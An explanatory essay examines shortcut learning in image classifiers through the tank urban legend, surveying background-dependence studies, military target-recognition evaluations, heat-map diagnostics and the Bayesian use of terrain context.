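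Cropping halved the gap between familiar and new sites, but the background may not account for all of that improvement. Cropping also enlarges the animal and removes the need to locate it. This made the task easier even at familiar sites, where the error fell by 11 points although the background was not a problem there. The remaining gap of 11 points could come from differences in lighting and cameras, or from the ground still visible inside the box. The experiment therefore gives a reliable measurement of how much worse the network performs at a new site, but only a rough estimate of how much the background contributes. Researchers still use the collection to study the effects of changing location. *WildIng* (2026), for example, combines it with photographs from the Serengeti to study shifts between continents.

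### The same object on different backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and used software to cut out the objects and paste them onto other backgrounds. The new backgrounds came from other pictures of the same class in one test set and from pictures of randomly chosen classes in another. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the background's class from the effect of the editing.

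The table shows the least and the most accurate of five networks that they trained on the nine classes. The chance level is 11%.

| Test pictures | Least accurate network | Most accurate network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% | 97.6% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 76.2% | 91.0% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 54.2% | 78.0% |
| Background alone | 41.5% | 45.7% |

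The most accurate network lost 6.6 points from the editing itself and another 13 when the background no longer matched. Five other networks, trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, lost between 6 and 14 points from the mismatch. Xiao and colleagues suspected that training on more classes or images made those networks less dependent on the background, but a preliminary check supported neither explanation.

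The paper's abstract says that more accurate networks tend to depend less on backgrounds, but its table supports a narrower claim. The better network lost less accuracy when the background changed, though it was also slightly better at identifying the class from a background with no object in it. It had learned more about backgrounds and was also better at recognizing an object when the background matched a different class.

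The study's most quoted figure is that 87.5% of objects were vulnerable to a misleading background, meaning that for each of them the researchers could find at least one background that made the network name the background's class. Because the researchers searched deliberately for such backgrounds, the figure is little guide to how the network handles ordinary pictures. A single background could still be very effective. The worst insect background made one network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

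Newer networks have the same dependence. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on objects pasted onto 1,137 backgrounds, from which they had first removed the original objects and filled in the holes. They wanted to know whether accuracy falls gradually as the background becomes less related to the object. To measure how related two classes are, they took the list of weights that a trained classifier uses for each class, *u* for one and *v* for the other, and calculated

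distance = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The distance is small when the classifier uses similar features to recognize both classes. The researchers put the results from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. In all 35 models, accuracy fell as the distance grew, and it was 9 to 19 points lower with the most distant backgrounds than with the closest.

This distance measure is somewhat circular, because it uses classifiers to predict the errors of classifiers. Bersch and colleagues found the same decline in accuracy with distances based on several independently trained networks, but different curves with distances based on language or a dictionary of word meanings. Accuracy therefore falls as scenes become less familiar visually, as measured by networks' representations, and a person's sense of which scenes are odd may be a poor guide to where a network will fail.

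Natural scenes caused most of the loss of accuracy, while accuracy more often rose with distance when the background showed human activity or objects. The researchers suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. If that is right, vehicles in open country may be harder to recognize.

Six representative models classified images correctly from the background alone 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% expected by chance for 1,000 classes. When objects were shown on plain backgrounds, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original pictures. The object was still the main source of information, as in the radar tests.

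The researchers also looked inside one network that divides each picture into small patches. In some of its errors, many patches pointed to the correct object but the final answer was wrong. In most of the additional errors on distant backgrounds, however, few patches showed evidence of the object. A conflicting background can apparently prevent a network from detecting an object that is in plain view.

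### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from pictures together with text, so users can ask about objects in ordinary words. The simplest kind, which includes OpenAI's CLIP, scores how well a description fits a picture. The CLIP models that Bersch and colleagues tested became less accurate as distance increased, as the other models did.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested such models on 23,176 composite pictures of birds, keeping each bird's position and size fixed. Moving birds from their usual type of background to the unusual type lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons, and moving birds the other way raised it in all 12. The comparisons covered several models, procedures and groups of birds.

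As a control, the researchers replaced some backgrounds with others of the same type. In the main comparison for OpenAI's model, changing the type shifted the score for the original answer 1.67 times as much as the control did, so a new background of the same type caused about 60% as large a shift. That smaller shift may come partly from the editing and partly from details of the scene unrelated to its type.

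The background can help or hurt object recognition in models that answer questions in full sentences. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), removing the background raised LLaVA's object recognition from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%. The effect may depend on how clearly the object is visible. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), plain backgrounds helped models when the object was clear, but the original background helped when a silhouette hid the object's details. Blurring the background worked best overall, probably because it removed distracting objects while keeping a general impression of the scene.

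*Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested six models on pictures in which researchers had replaced one object with a different one. When asked whether the original object was there, the models wrongly answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. The surroundings could have suggested the missing object, but a model that tends to answer yes to any question would produce the same figures. Distinguishing these explanations would require also asking about objects that don't suit the scene. The six models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion weights, so the rates may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

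### Insects in alcohol and fish on boats

The closest documented parallel to the tank story comes from insect research. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a comment by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich about his project, which stored insects of 54 classes in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class. Student workers photographed one box at a time, and bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days. The trained classifier performed surprisingly well, but a heat map showed that it was "reading the bubble patterns and ignoring the specimens".

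Dietterich ran the project, and the episode embarrassed him, so he had little reason to invent it. His account is much better evidence than any version of the tank story. But he gives no accuracy figures and mentions no test in which the team removed the bubbles, so the claim that the classifier ignored the insects depends on the heat map.

The bubbles may also not fully explain the classifier's accuracy. If the students finished six boxes a day, a bubble pattern that identified only the day would improve a guess from 1 in 54 (about 2%) to 1 in 6 (about 17%). A "surprisingly good" classifier would have to do better than that. Perhaps the bubbles also differed from box to box, or the classifier used the insects more than the heat map suggested. Dietterich recommended photographing specimens in random order, even when nobody knows what might go wrong. In either case, this would have broken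 the link between the bubbles and the labels.

The same collection of examples includes another report by a participant, Gidi Shperber's 2017 account of a competition on the website Kaggle to identify fish in photographs from fishing boats. He adapted an ImageNet network that solved the task almost immediately on his own data but failed on the competition's validation pictures. Each boat caught its own kinds of fish and the boat was visible in every picture, so one could predict the kind of fish from the boat.

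### Why there are so few military tests

Comparable public tests on military vehicles, aircraft or ships are scarce, whether in photographs or thermal images. For tanks, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* mentions a small 2017 demonstration of Henderson and Rothe's program for drawing heat maps. Hiding the sky in a picture of a tank did not affect a standard image network's output, but hiding the tank's treads did, so the network evidently used the tank in that picture. One picture can't show how often a network would rely on the ground, and a network trained on a military collection might behave differently.

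Part of the reason is that pictures of military targets are hard to get. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that a company can film pedestrians from many angles, but an air force cannot do that with Chinese or Russian missiles. It may have plenty of satellite or drone images of a target and hardly any from the ground. Testing on new backgrounds requires pictures of the same vehicle in several places, and such a collection is most likely to lack those.

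Secrecy and commercial interest also limit what gets published, as they did in the 1960s. A contractor has little reason to publish a test that its product failed, so the shortage of published failures is weak evidence that target-recognition systems work.

Public collections with thermal images could fill some of this gap, but filming at a single site limits their use. For example, researchers could use the Fort Carson collection for background-only training, but they would also need images from other sites to test a recognizer on new terrain.

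In thermal images, the background can provide a cue even if every vehicle drives along the same track on a single range. The ground warms during the day and cools at night, and different materials change temperature at different rates. If the crew filmed one vehicle in the morning and another in the evening, the contrast between soil and trees would differ, and a classifier could use it to tell the vehicles apart. Engine heat could also become a shortcut if one vehicle had just been driven and another had stood still. Training on the background alone would not detect that cue, because it is on the vehicle itself.

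*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* reports the closest infrared measurement, a drop in the detection of people on held-out blocks of images. The researchers did not test the background separately.

### The Air Force's missile detector

In December 2021, the press reported a remark by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, about an experimental target recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on images from a sensor used to look for a single missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it images from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was then right only about 25% of the time but confident that it was right 90% of the time.

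Simpson described changes in the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles. He did not mention the background, although the case is sometimes told as a modern version of the tank story. The change of angle alone could have greatly reduced performance, because a missile launcher looks very different from above, and smaller changes of angle caused large losses in Shaya's radar experiments. The background must have changed as well, since a camera pointing straight down captures different parts of the scene from one pointing across it. Nobody reported a test that separated these causes, so the case is good evidence of distribution shift but no evidence of a background shortcut.

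The figures are hard to interpret because Simpson gave neither the number of images nor the chance level. A result of 25% would be poor with two possible answers but fair with forty. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* calls the target a surface-to-air missile, while the other article calls it a surface-to-surface missile. The account is credible in outline, since it comes from a senior officer describing his own service's program, but not in detail.

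Simpson was more worried about the program's confidence than its accuracy. If its stated confidence was 90%, an analyst who trusted that figure would expect 10 wrong answers in 100 but get 75. A recognizer that became less confident as it lost accuracy in new settings would be much safer, because its users would know when to check its answers.

### Missile seekers and German trees

The anonymous Reddit comment about Army missile seekers is hearsay, but it is unusually specific about the evidence. According to the comment, the seekers still reported hits when testers put other vehicles among the same German trees, and they missed tanks in the desert. If these tests happened, they resemble a sensible experiment, but the results would also fit a seeker that had learned to find vehicles of any kind and failed in the desert. If the seekers were thermal, for example, hot sand could have hidden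 a warm tank. Testing the seekers on a forest with no vehicle in it would have settled the matter, but the comment doesn't mention such a test.

Alexander Harrowell's 2017 version of the tank story, also in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, offers a natural explanation for a weather cue. He wrote that a 1980s network found Soviet tanks in reconnaissance photographs because the Red Army usually trained in good weather, and satellites could only see the tanks under a clear sky anyway. The point about training is plausible, since armies do choose when to train. But the point about satellites weakens the story, because they would also need a clear sky to photograph empty ground. Both sets of pictures would then show fine weather, and the network could not have used it to tell them apart.

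## Whether a modern network would make the same mistake

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also asks whether a network built with the methods of 2017 could end up measuring nothing but average brightness. Branwen's answer is that it could, but that it is much less likely than in the 1960s, for six reasons:

1. Developers commonly normalize the pixel values of their images, which tends to remove differences in overall brightness.
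2. They also use data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. They shift, crop, flip and recolor the pictures, and brighten or darken them. If every tank appears in both bright and dark copies, brightness says little about the label.
3. Convolutional networks are built to find edges and small geometric patterns, not averages over a whole image.
4. Even for a few hundred pictures, developers usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes. These come from many people, places and cameras, so few tricks work for many classes at once, and further training will not easily displace the general features the network has learned.
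5. Routine checks would raise the alarm. Pictures of the network's filters would look like random noise, and heat maps would not settle on the tank.
6. An army would want to know where in the picture the tank is, and a network that measured only brightness could not locate it better than by guessing.

The mistake would have to get past every one of these steps to reach the field. Branwen concludes that a normally trained network is highly unlikely to fail exactly as the story describes, or at least to be deployed before anyone notices.

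### Normalization and varied lighting

How much normalization removes depends on the method. The thorough kind treats each image separately. It subtracts the image's average brightness *m* from every pixel value *I* and divides by the image's own spread σ:

*I*′ = (*I* − *m*) / σ

If stronger light multiplies every value by *a* and adds *c*, the average becomes *am* + *c* and the spread becomes *a*σ, so *I*′ stays the same. A network that receives only *I*′ cannot measure overall brightness.

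Other methods do far less. According to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the only such step in VGG, a widely used family of networks, is subtracting the training set's average color from each pixel. Suppose the sunny pictures in a collection average 140 on the brightness scale and the cloudy ones 100. Subtracting the common average of 120 gives +20 and −20, which still differ by 40.

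Even the thorough method removes only changes that affect every pixel in the same way. It leaves shadows in place, as Philco's filter did, and it also leaves the pattern of the ground. Shaya stretched the contrast of each radar chip separately, but a pretrained network could still identify vehicles from the ground alone, and the background reduced its accuracy in new scenes.

The evidence for augmentation is better. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examined traces that cameras and image-processing software leave in photographs, most of them invisible to people. These are similar to the difference in Minsky's version of the tank story, in which somebody had developed two rolls of film differently. The researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 settings for JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking photograph files. For each version of the collection, they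 compressed a chosen share of the images with their class's setting and the rest with a random one, then trained a network on the result.

When the link between compression and class was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed by class in the same way. A test set held out from the altered collection would therefore have made the worst networks look like the best. Weak links did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

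In a separate experiment on unaltered ImageNet pictures, training with random color changes, blurring and conversion to gray greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to these traces. Blurring alone reduced sensitivity to processing traces but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces. This supports Branwen, though the network's standard training already included augmentation and had not removed the sensitivity.

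Augmentation also varies only what the developer thinks to vary. Brightening a photograph, for example, leaves the tank in the same clearing. When Li and colleagues randomized the brightness of the background clutter in MSTAR images, the largest networks still used the ground almost as much as before.

### Edges and pretrained features

A convolutional network can easily compute average brightness. A three-by-three filter with every weight set to 1/9 replaces each pixel with the average of its neighborhood. Many such networks then average each filter's output over the whole image, which gives nearly the average brightness of the picture. The convolutional design may make this less likely but does not prevent it, and many newer networks are not convolutional. A preference for edges would not make a network favor tanks either, since branches, furrows and shadows also have edges.

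*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) tested pretraining more directly by adding a faint color tint to ImageNet pictures. Half the training pictures had a tint matched to their class, and the other half had a random tint. In the test set, every tint was random. Pretrained networks did hardly better on this test set than networks trained from scratch that were equally accurate on pictures tinted like the training set. When the training pictures had no tint and the test pictures did, pretraining helped substantially. The paper's rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with conditions missing from the training data but not with misleading patterns in it.

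They also proved a result for a simple linear model that explains why. In that model, training determines the weights in every direction in which the training data vary, regardless of the starting weights. Pretraining sets the starting weights, so it matters only in directions in which the training data never vary.

The tank story is a special case that partly favors Branwen, because its two cues never vary separately. Suppose a tank's shape counts as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and brightness counts as +1 in sunshine and −1 under cloud. Suppose also that pretraining has left a weight of 2 on shape and 0 on brightness. Since the cues always agree, each training step raises both weights by the same amount, and shape stays ahead by 2. A sunny wood without a tank then scores −2, so the network correctly classifies it as "no tank".

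But if brightness is the stronger signal, at +3 and −3, its weight grows three times as fast. Once the weight on shape has grown by *d*, the empty sunny wood scores

3 × 3*d* − (2 + *d*) = 8*d* − 2

which is wrong as soon as *d* passes 0.25. At that point the model already gives its training pictures a probability of about 99% of being right, so whether it fails depends on when the developers stop. Pretraining gives the intended cue a head start that a strong enough shortcut can overtake.

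Large, varied collections also contain such patterns, because people photograph different subjects in different ways. Stojnić and colleagues found that in a collection of captioned web pictures, football pictures tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The link between subject and compression was slightly stronger in a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes than in the usual one with 1,000 (0.067 against 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). Networks pretrained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to these traces, though their training also differed in small ways.

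Pretraining also weakens one of Branwen's other safeguards. As Branwen notes, developers often keep a pretrained network's early layers fixed. The filters in those layers would then look like normal edge detectors even if the later layers used them only to tell sunshine from cloud.

### The Picasso demonstration

Henderson and Rothe (2017) used the tank story in *Picasso* to introduce their free heat-map software. They asked whether the software could have helped the army's researchers, and tried it on a VGG network already trained on ImageNet, using a photograph of a tank.

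The program covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the probability of each class changes. According to the developers' article for Eclipse, a software foundation, the network gave the whole picture a 94% probability of being a tank. Covering parts of the sky made little difference, but covering parts of the treads greatly reduced that probability and could raise the probability of "half-track", a vehicle with ordinary wheels in front. A saliency map was also brightest around the tank.

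The result for the treads is the informative one, because a network that measured average brightness would have kept its answer whether a small patch of sky or the treads disappeared.

The demonstration does not show that the software would have caught the army's mistake, because this network was never trained on photographs of tanks in sunshine and woods under cloud. A proper test would train a network on such photographs and see whether people notice the problem when they look at the heat maps. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with wolves and snow, and most of their students noticed. In a real project, Dietterich's team used a heat map to find the bubbles in its insect photographs. These are good reasons to expect heat maps to expose some background shortcuts.

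*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows how heat maps can fail to reveal a planted shortcut. A classifier had learned to associate a small patch with sheep, and it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM map of one such error highlighted mainly the sheep. No map of that picture could highlight the cause, because the patch was missing from it. Similarly, if a network has learned to associate tanks with sunshine and overlooks a tank on a cloudy day, a heat map of that photo cannot highlight the missing sunshine.

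Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, add that most users of heat maps inspect them by eye, one image at a time, and assume the shortcut is visible to a person. Grouping the maps by computer, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, reduces the need to inspect each one. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that this method struggled when the cues were complex or when very few training images broke the link between cue and label.

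### Locating the tank

Branwen's point about location is very strong against a brightness detector, because average brightness does not show where a vehicle is. It is weaker against other background cues. A detector may find the vehicle correctly and pass a chip to a classifier that identifies it partly from the grass. If the grass misleads the classifier, the operator would see a box in the right place with the wrong name. Tests on MSTAR would not expose a failure to locate the vehicle, since every vehicle is already in the center of its chip.

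Training a network to outline the target may still help. HDANet, which is trained this way, did best on new scenes in ATRNet-STAR, though it was wrong about two-thirds of the time.

### From average brightness to backgrounds in general

The six reasons make a good case for the narrow claim that a network measuring only average brightness would now probably be noticed. The most convincing are the practices of normalizing each image separately, varying the light during training and having the network locate the tank. A developer can still skip all three, and Leask, Armstrong and Gorman deliberately built a brightness-based tank classifier.

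Branwen also argues more broadly that misleading patterns in training data surely cause occasional failures but do not seem to be "a particularly serious or common problem" in practice. Branwen's reasons are that people routinely use image networks successfully in new settings, and that if the problem were common, critics could name many deployed systems that it had made useless.

Branwen first cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, in which an older kind of classifier trained to recognize cars in ImageNet scored 57% on ImageNet but 36% on PASCAL. Branwen interprets the study optimistically because accuracy never fell to near zero between any two collections, but avoiding near-zero accuracy is a low standard for a system that picks targets. Branwen also cites later studies that found only small losses on newly collected test images. One of them introduced ImageNet-V2, which Cohen-Wang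 and colleagues describe as closely resembling ImageNet, so its results reveal little about performance in unfamiliar settings.

A shortcut usually does only partial damage, so asking for examples of systems that became useless also sets the standard too high. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports reliance on a shortcut that barely changed accuracy and could stay hidden in a standard evaluation, so it might never be reported as a failure.

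More recent systems still have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best models of the time frequently relied on them. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights wrongly reported that an object was present in 61% of cases when it received only the background, and in 65% when software had painted the object out. Both studies used cases chosen to reveal the fault, so they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. But they show that the fault is easy to find in modern models, and together with the radar results they make the broad claim hard to defend for target recognition.

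### When errors supply their own correction

Branwen adds that such failures tend to be self-limiting, because the mistakes a system makes in continuous use provide counterexamples for training its next version. If a tank detector raises the alarm at every sunny wood, its users soon have plenty of pictures of sunny woods without tanks, and training on them breaks the link between sunshine and tanks.

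Correcting a network's mistakes in use requires somebody to find out the right answer, attach it to the image and retrain the system before its next use. A service that sorts holiday photographs can get corrections from its users every day. A military recognizer may get very few in peacetime, when it mostly encounters its own side's vehicles on familiar ranges. In war, people may never find out what was at the edge of a distant forest.

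Analysts also correct only the pictures that a system flags. Suppose it screens 1,000 pictures, 50 of which show tanks, and flags 130 for an analyst. Thirty of those show tanks, so the analyst corrects 100 false alarms. The other 20 tanks are among the 870 pictures that nobody checks. If the developers later use those 870 as examples of empty ground, they will train the system to overlook the tanks it missed. To prevent this, analysts would have to check a random sample of the unflagged pictures too.

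A few counterexamples may not be enough to stop a network from relying on a shortcut. In an experiment by Puli and colleagues, the model memorized the exceptions and kept using the shortcut for everything else. Delzer and Bender warn that this can happen when exceptions are rare.

Feedback could be much faster for an army that flies many drones, records their video and later inspects the ground. The argument is also sound for test ranges, where crews know where every vehicle is. It is weakest for a new enemy vehicle in a new place, because the first errors there may matter most.

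### Should teachers go on telling the story?

People who retell the story mostly defend it as an illustration. Fraser thought it didn't matter whether the story was true, and Yudkowsky used it to explain "one of the most fundamental problems in the field of supervised learning". The story is short and students remember it. It has also had some practical use, since Henderson and Rothe presented their software as protection against this kind of mistake.

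Branwen thinks that people should stop telling the tank story. Discussion of AI already relies too much on fiction, and a legend doesn't show how common or serious the problem is. Researchers who build diagnostic tools also need real cases to test them on. Branwen also fears that the story makes people complacent. Especially in versions set in the recent past, it makes neural networks look like toys, with failures that are blatant, funny and easy to explain once somebody looks at the pictures. Finally, Branwen considers a badly chosen goal more dangerous than bad data. For example, more representative data would not have fixed a program that learned to drive a racing boat in circles, hitting targets for points, instead of finishing the race.

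The charge of complacency is the most serious, but it also counts against Branwen's own broad claim. In the story, the network fails completely on the first new pictures, whereas a real recognizer may lose only part of its accuracy, and only in some places, and still report high confidence. A student who expects complete failure could easily miss a partial one.

The story may also not work well as a warning. Dietterich's team photographed its insects one class at a time, which he later called "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". He evidently knew the story when he wrote that, and if he knew it before the photographs were taken, it did not prevent the mistake. His advice to randomize the order is more useful than the legend, which gives students a reason to be suspicious but no procedure to follow.

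Teachers can use a true story instead of the tank legend. Dietterich's bubbles are just as easy to remember. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also suggests the Soviet anti-tank dogs of the Second World War, which had trained on Soviet tanks and ran toward those instead of German ones, apparently because they recognized the fuel. A teacher who still prefers the legend can follow it with the camera-trap experiment, which measured how much worse a network did at new sites.

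## When surroundings are legitimate evidence

The background is sometimes legitimate evidence. Tanks need ground that can bear their weight, so a dark shape beside a road is more likely to be a tank than the same shape in the middle of a lake. Removing all surroundings from the images would lose this information. It is hard to use it without also using accidents of how the images were collected, such as sunshine or a particular patch of grass.

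### Bayes' rule and double counting

Bayes' rule, used earlier to weigh the missing records, also gives the weight that surroundings deserve. For a spot that might hold a tank,

odds after seeing the shape = odds before × *P*(shape | tank) / *P*(shape | no tank)

Suppose the fraction at the end, known as the likelihood ratio, is 20, meaning the shape is 20 times as likely to be seen if a tank is there as if one isn't. In terrain where the odds of a tank at any one spot are 1 to 1,000, the odds become 20 to 1,000, a probability of about 2%. Beside a road, where the odds start at 1 to 50, they become 20 to 50, or about 29%. A report from the roadside therefore deserves far more attention, even though the vehicle looks the same in both places.

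The probability a network reports may not reflect this difference. If half the training pictures showed tanks, the network learned with prior odds of 1 to 1 and would give this shape a 95% probability of being a tank. An engineer can correct the figure by dividing the network's odds by the odds of a tank in the training pictures, then multiplying by the odds of a tank in the field.

That correction goes wrong if the network has already learned about roads. In the example, a roadside location raises the odds of a tank twentyfold. A network trained on whole pictures may have learned this, in which case its likelihood ratio for the shape beside the road is 20 × 20 = 400. If the engineer then multiplies by the roadside odds of 1 to 50, the road is counted twice and the result is 8 to 1, or 89%. The engineer should have used the general odds of 1 to 1,000, which give 29% again.

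If *e* is the appearance of the target and *t* the terrain, the correct combination is

odds(tank | *e*, *t*) = odds(tank | *e*) × odds(tank | *t*) / odds(tank)

Dividing by the prior odds keeps them from being counted twice, since both terms in the numerator include them. The formula assumes that terrain does not affect how a tank, or an empty spot, looks. This is often only roughly true. For example, crews who park at the edge of a wood for cover also hide part of the tank.

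### How people use surroundings

Photo interpreters use context deliberately. *Interpreting an Aerial Photograph*, a guide from the National Collection of Aerial Photography (NCAP), gives the example of a gas holder, a factory chimney and a roundabout, which all look circular from above. An interpreter can tell them apart because the gas holder is next to a gasworks, the chimney is inside a factory and the roundabout is at a road junction. For military objects in the field, the guide recommends looking for tracks, emplacements and trenches.

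In the 1960s, Azriel Rosenfeld wrote in *Automatic Imagery Interpretation* that a person may find it easier to identify part of an image than a whole image, because the part has a context. He expected the opposite for a machine. He also thought a machine might consistently tell which pictures contained a certain object without being able to locate it, which he found hard to imagine in a person. The network in the tank story had this ability.

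There have been few experiments on people. Olzak (1978), in *Detection of Multiple-Vehicle Targets in Realistic Terrain*, tested the effect of roads in a study for the US Navy. She overlaid photographs of scale-model Soviet T-62 tanks on 12 aerial photographs of real terrain. The tanks were on or near a major road in six scenes and away from one in the other six. Twenty-five Hughes Aircraft employees, in five groups of five, searched all 12 scenes for 30 seconds each. Each group looked for one kind of target: a single tank, a cluster of three or nine tanks, or a convoy of three or nine tanks.

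Viewers looking for a single tank did much better when it was near a road. More than half of their detections near roads came within five seconds, while hardly anyone found a tank away from the roads that quickly. With three or nine tanks, the roads made almost no difference. Olzak concluded that people search roads first when they expect one tank but change strategy when they expect several, perhaps because a group of tanks stands out enough to look for directly.

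Olzak did not show the same photograph with the tank on the road and then off it, so the roadside scenes may have been easier. But the viewers who looked for three tanks searched the same scenes and missed about a quarter of their targets. Easier scenes could have helped them but did not, which supports Olzak's explanation. The groups were small, though, and in one roadside scene none of the five viewers found the single tank.

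In *Line-Scan Imagery Interpretation*, a Dutch team including De Loor and Jurriens gave 30 trained interpreters photographs of a model village. The team arranged the village's vehicles and other movable objects in four ways to compare how easily the interpreters found them in different contexts. But the published results concern image sharpness and stereo viewing, so they don't show whether context helped.

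Machines may have the most room to improve on false alarms. In *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*, Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997) reported US Army tests in which people and ATR systems searched the same images. Both found slightly more than two-thirds of the targets on average, but the systems raised 8.2 false alarms per square degree of view, compared with 0.23 for people, even though the scenes were fairly uncluttered. Ratches and colleagues suggest that contextual information could help a system reject some candidates. Their comparison does not prove that people used context this way. People were also twice as good at telling eight vehicle types apart (59% against 29%), so they may have raised fewer false alarms because they recognized the targets better.

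### Context in machine recognition

Computer-vision researchers generally treat context as useful. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review, explains that context reduces the area a program has to search and helps when an object is hidden or rotated and its own edges and corners are not enough to identify it. For instance, a program may identify a wheel from the rest of the car. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which networks lost accuracy when objects appeared on plain backgrounds.

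*Contextual Object Detection with a Few Relevant Neighbors* (2017) improved detection on PASCAL and COCO, another public collection of photographs, by using the positions of other objects in the scene. It also found that it was generally hard to learn that one object makes another less likely, and virtually impossible to learn this in a way that improved the results when the context strongly conflicted with the detector's output. Context learned this way is therefore better at supporting detections than at overruling them, but a military system most needs to overrule false alarms.

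The US Army built a system that relied on context much more openly. Esch (1992), in *Imagery Exploitation System/Balanced Technology Initiative*, described software for finding military units in radar images, which was to search an area of ten by ten nautical miles in under five minutes. It worked roughly as follows:

1. A detector marked everything that might be a vehicle. The engineers wanted it to find over 90% of the vehicles, even if more than half of its detections were false.
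2. The software deleted detections on "no-go" terrain, where vehicles could not drive.
3. It grouped the remaining detections into clusters of a plausible size and density, using only those with a likelihood ratio of at least 10. About 90% of military vehicles reached that value, while half of the false alarms had a ratio of 1 or less.
4. It calculated how suitable the ground under each cluster was for a military unit, with nearness to roads as one of the cues.
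5. It compared the clusters with models of companies, battalions and larger units, and combined the evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked hypotheses with a probability for each.

To avoid double counting, the software entered each piece of evidence at only one level of the network, then updated the probabilities above and below that level.

In a blind test on 33 images, the system correctly identified 2 regiments, 45 battalions and 36 companies. These counts don't include units it missed or falsely detected. *Bayesian inference-based fusion of radar imagery, military forces and tactical terrain models* (Levitt, Winter and colleagues, 1995) cites an independent Army test on images of Iraqi forces from the 1991 Gulf War, in which expert analysts improved their performance by an average of 260% when the system processed the images first.

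Terrain probably contributed little to that improvement. In a second paper with the same title, from June 1992, Esch rated terrain as high-value evidence in Europe but low-value evidence in South West Asia, where the Iraqi forces were. Open desert has few obstacles, so terrain does little to narrow down where vehicles can be. Esch rated the grouping of nearby detections as high-value in South West Asia, so neighboring vehicles were probably the more useful context.

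The engineers expected units in both regions to form lines, Vs and other textbook patterns, but formations were less useful than they had hoped. In Europe, units that were moving, gathering or halted near a road did not keep to these patterns, and in South West Asia most units had similar patterns or none. Missed vehicles also disrupted the pattern matching. Artillery was an exception because physical constraints encourage regular patterns.

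*Bayesian Inference for Radar Imagery Based Surveillance*, a 1986 paper by Tod Levitt on the theory behind such systems, derives a formula for the probability that a military unit is present, based on its vehicles, their formation and the terrain under each one. Levitt assumed that the terrain was known "with absolute certainty". In practice, Esch's team later found that it could not reliably align radar images with maps, because mapmakers shift features slightly to keep a map readable, which changes the distances between them. The software could therefore assign a vehicle to the wrong terrain.

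### Four questions about a cue

To decide whether a cue is evidence or a shortcut, an engineer can ask:

1. Does the association hold where people will use the system?
2. Is there a reason for it that does not depend on how someone collected the images?
3. Can an opponent change it cheaply?
4. Does it bear on whether a target is present, or on which target it is?

Measurement can answer the first question. Suppose 60% of tanks in one region are within 100 meters of a road, but only 3% of the empty ground is. The likelihood ratio for being near a road is 60/3 = 20. If only 6% of tanks in a desert are that close to a road, and the figure for empty ground is still 3%, the ratio is 2. A system that kept using 20 in the desert would report 29% for the shape in the earlier example, when the correct figure is about 4%. It would also cut the odds by more than half for every tank farther from a road,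 although that distance is hardly evidence against a tank in the desert.

A good reason for an association helps predict where it will hold before anyone has measured it there. Heavy vehicles, for example, need firm ground in every country. The MSTAR images show a BTR-70 surrounded by particular grass, but there is no such reason for the two to appear together, so nobody should expect that link to hold at another site.

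The fourth question matters because a cue can be legitimate for one task and a shortcut for another. A road raises the odds of a T-62 and a T-72 by about the same factor, so it should barely help a classifier choose between them. A high background-only score on that task is therefore a warning. In detection, the same score may partly reflect real knowledge about where vehicles go. Location can sometimes help identify the type of vehicle too, for instance when intelligence reports place a unit with T-72s in the area. But such knowledge goes out of date, and an analyst can check it more easily in a dated report than in a network's weights.

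The answers differ for four common cues:

| Cue | Holds elsewhere? | Reason | Cost of changing it | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar shadow | Yes, after allowing for angle and slope | The vehicle blocks the beam | Moderate | Presence and type |
| Fresh tracks | On soft ground | Vehicles leave them | Low | Presence, now or recently |
| Runway under an aircraft | Mostly | Most aircraft need one | High | Presence, rarely type |
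| Cloudy sky | No | None | Low, by choosing another day | Neither |

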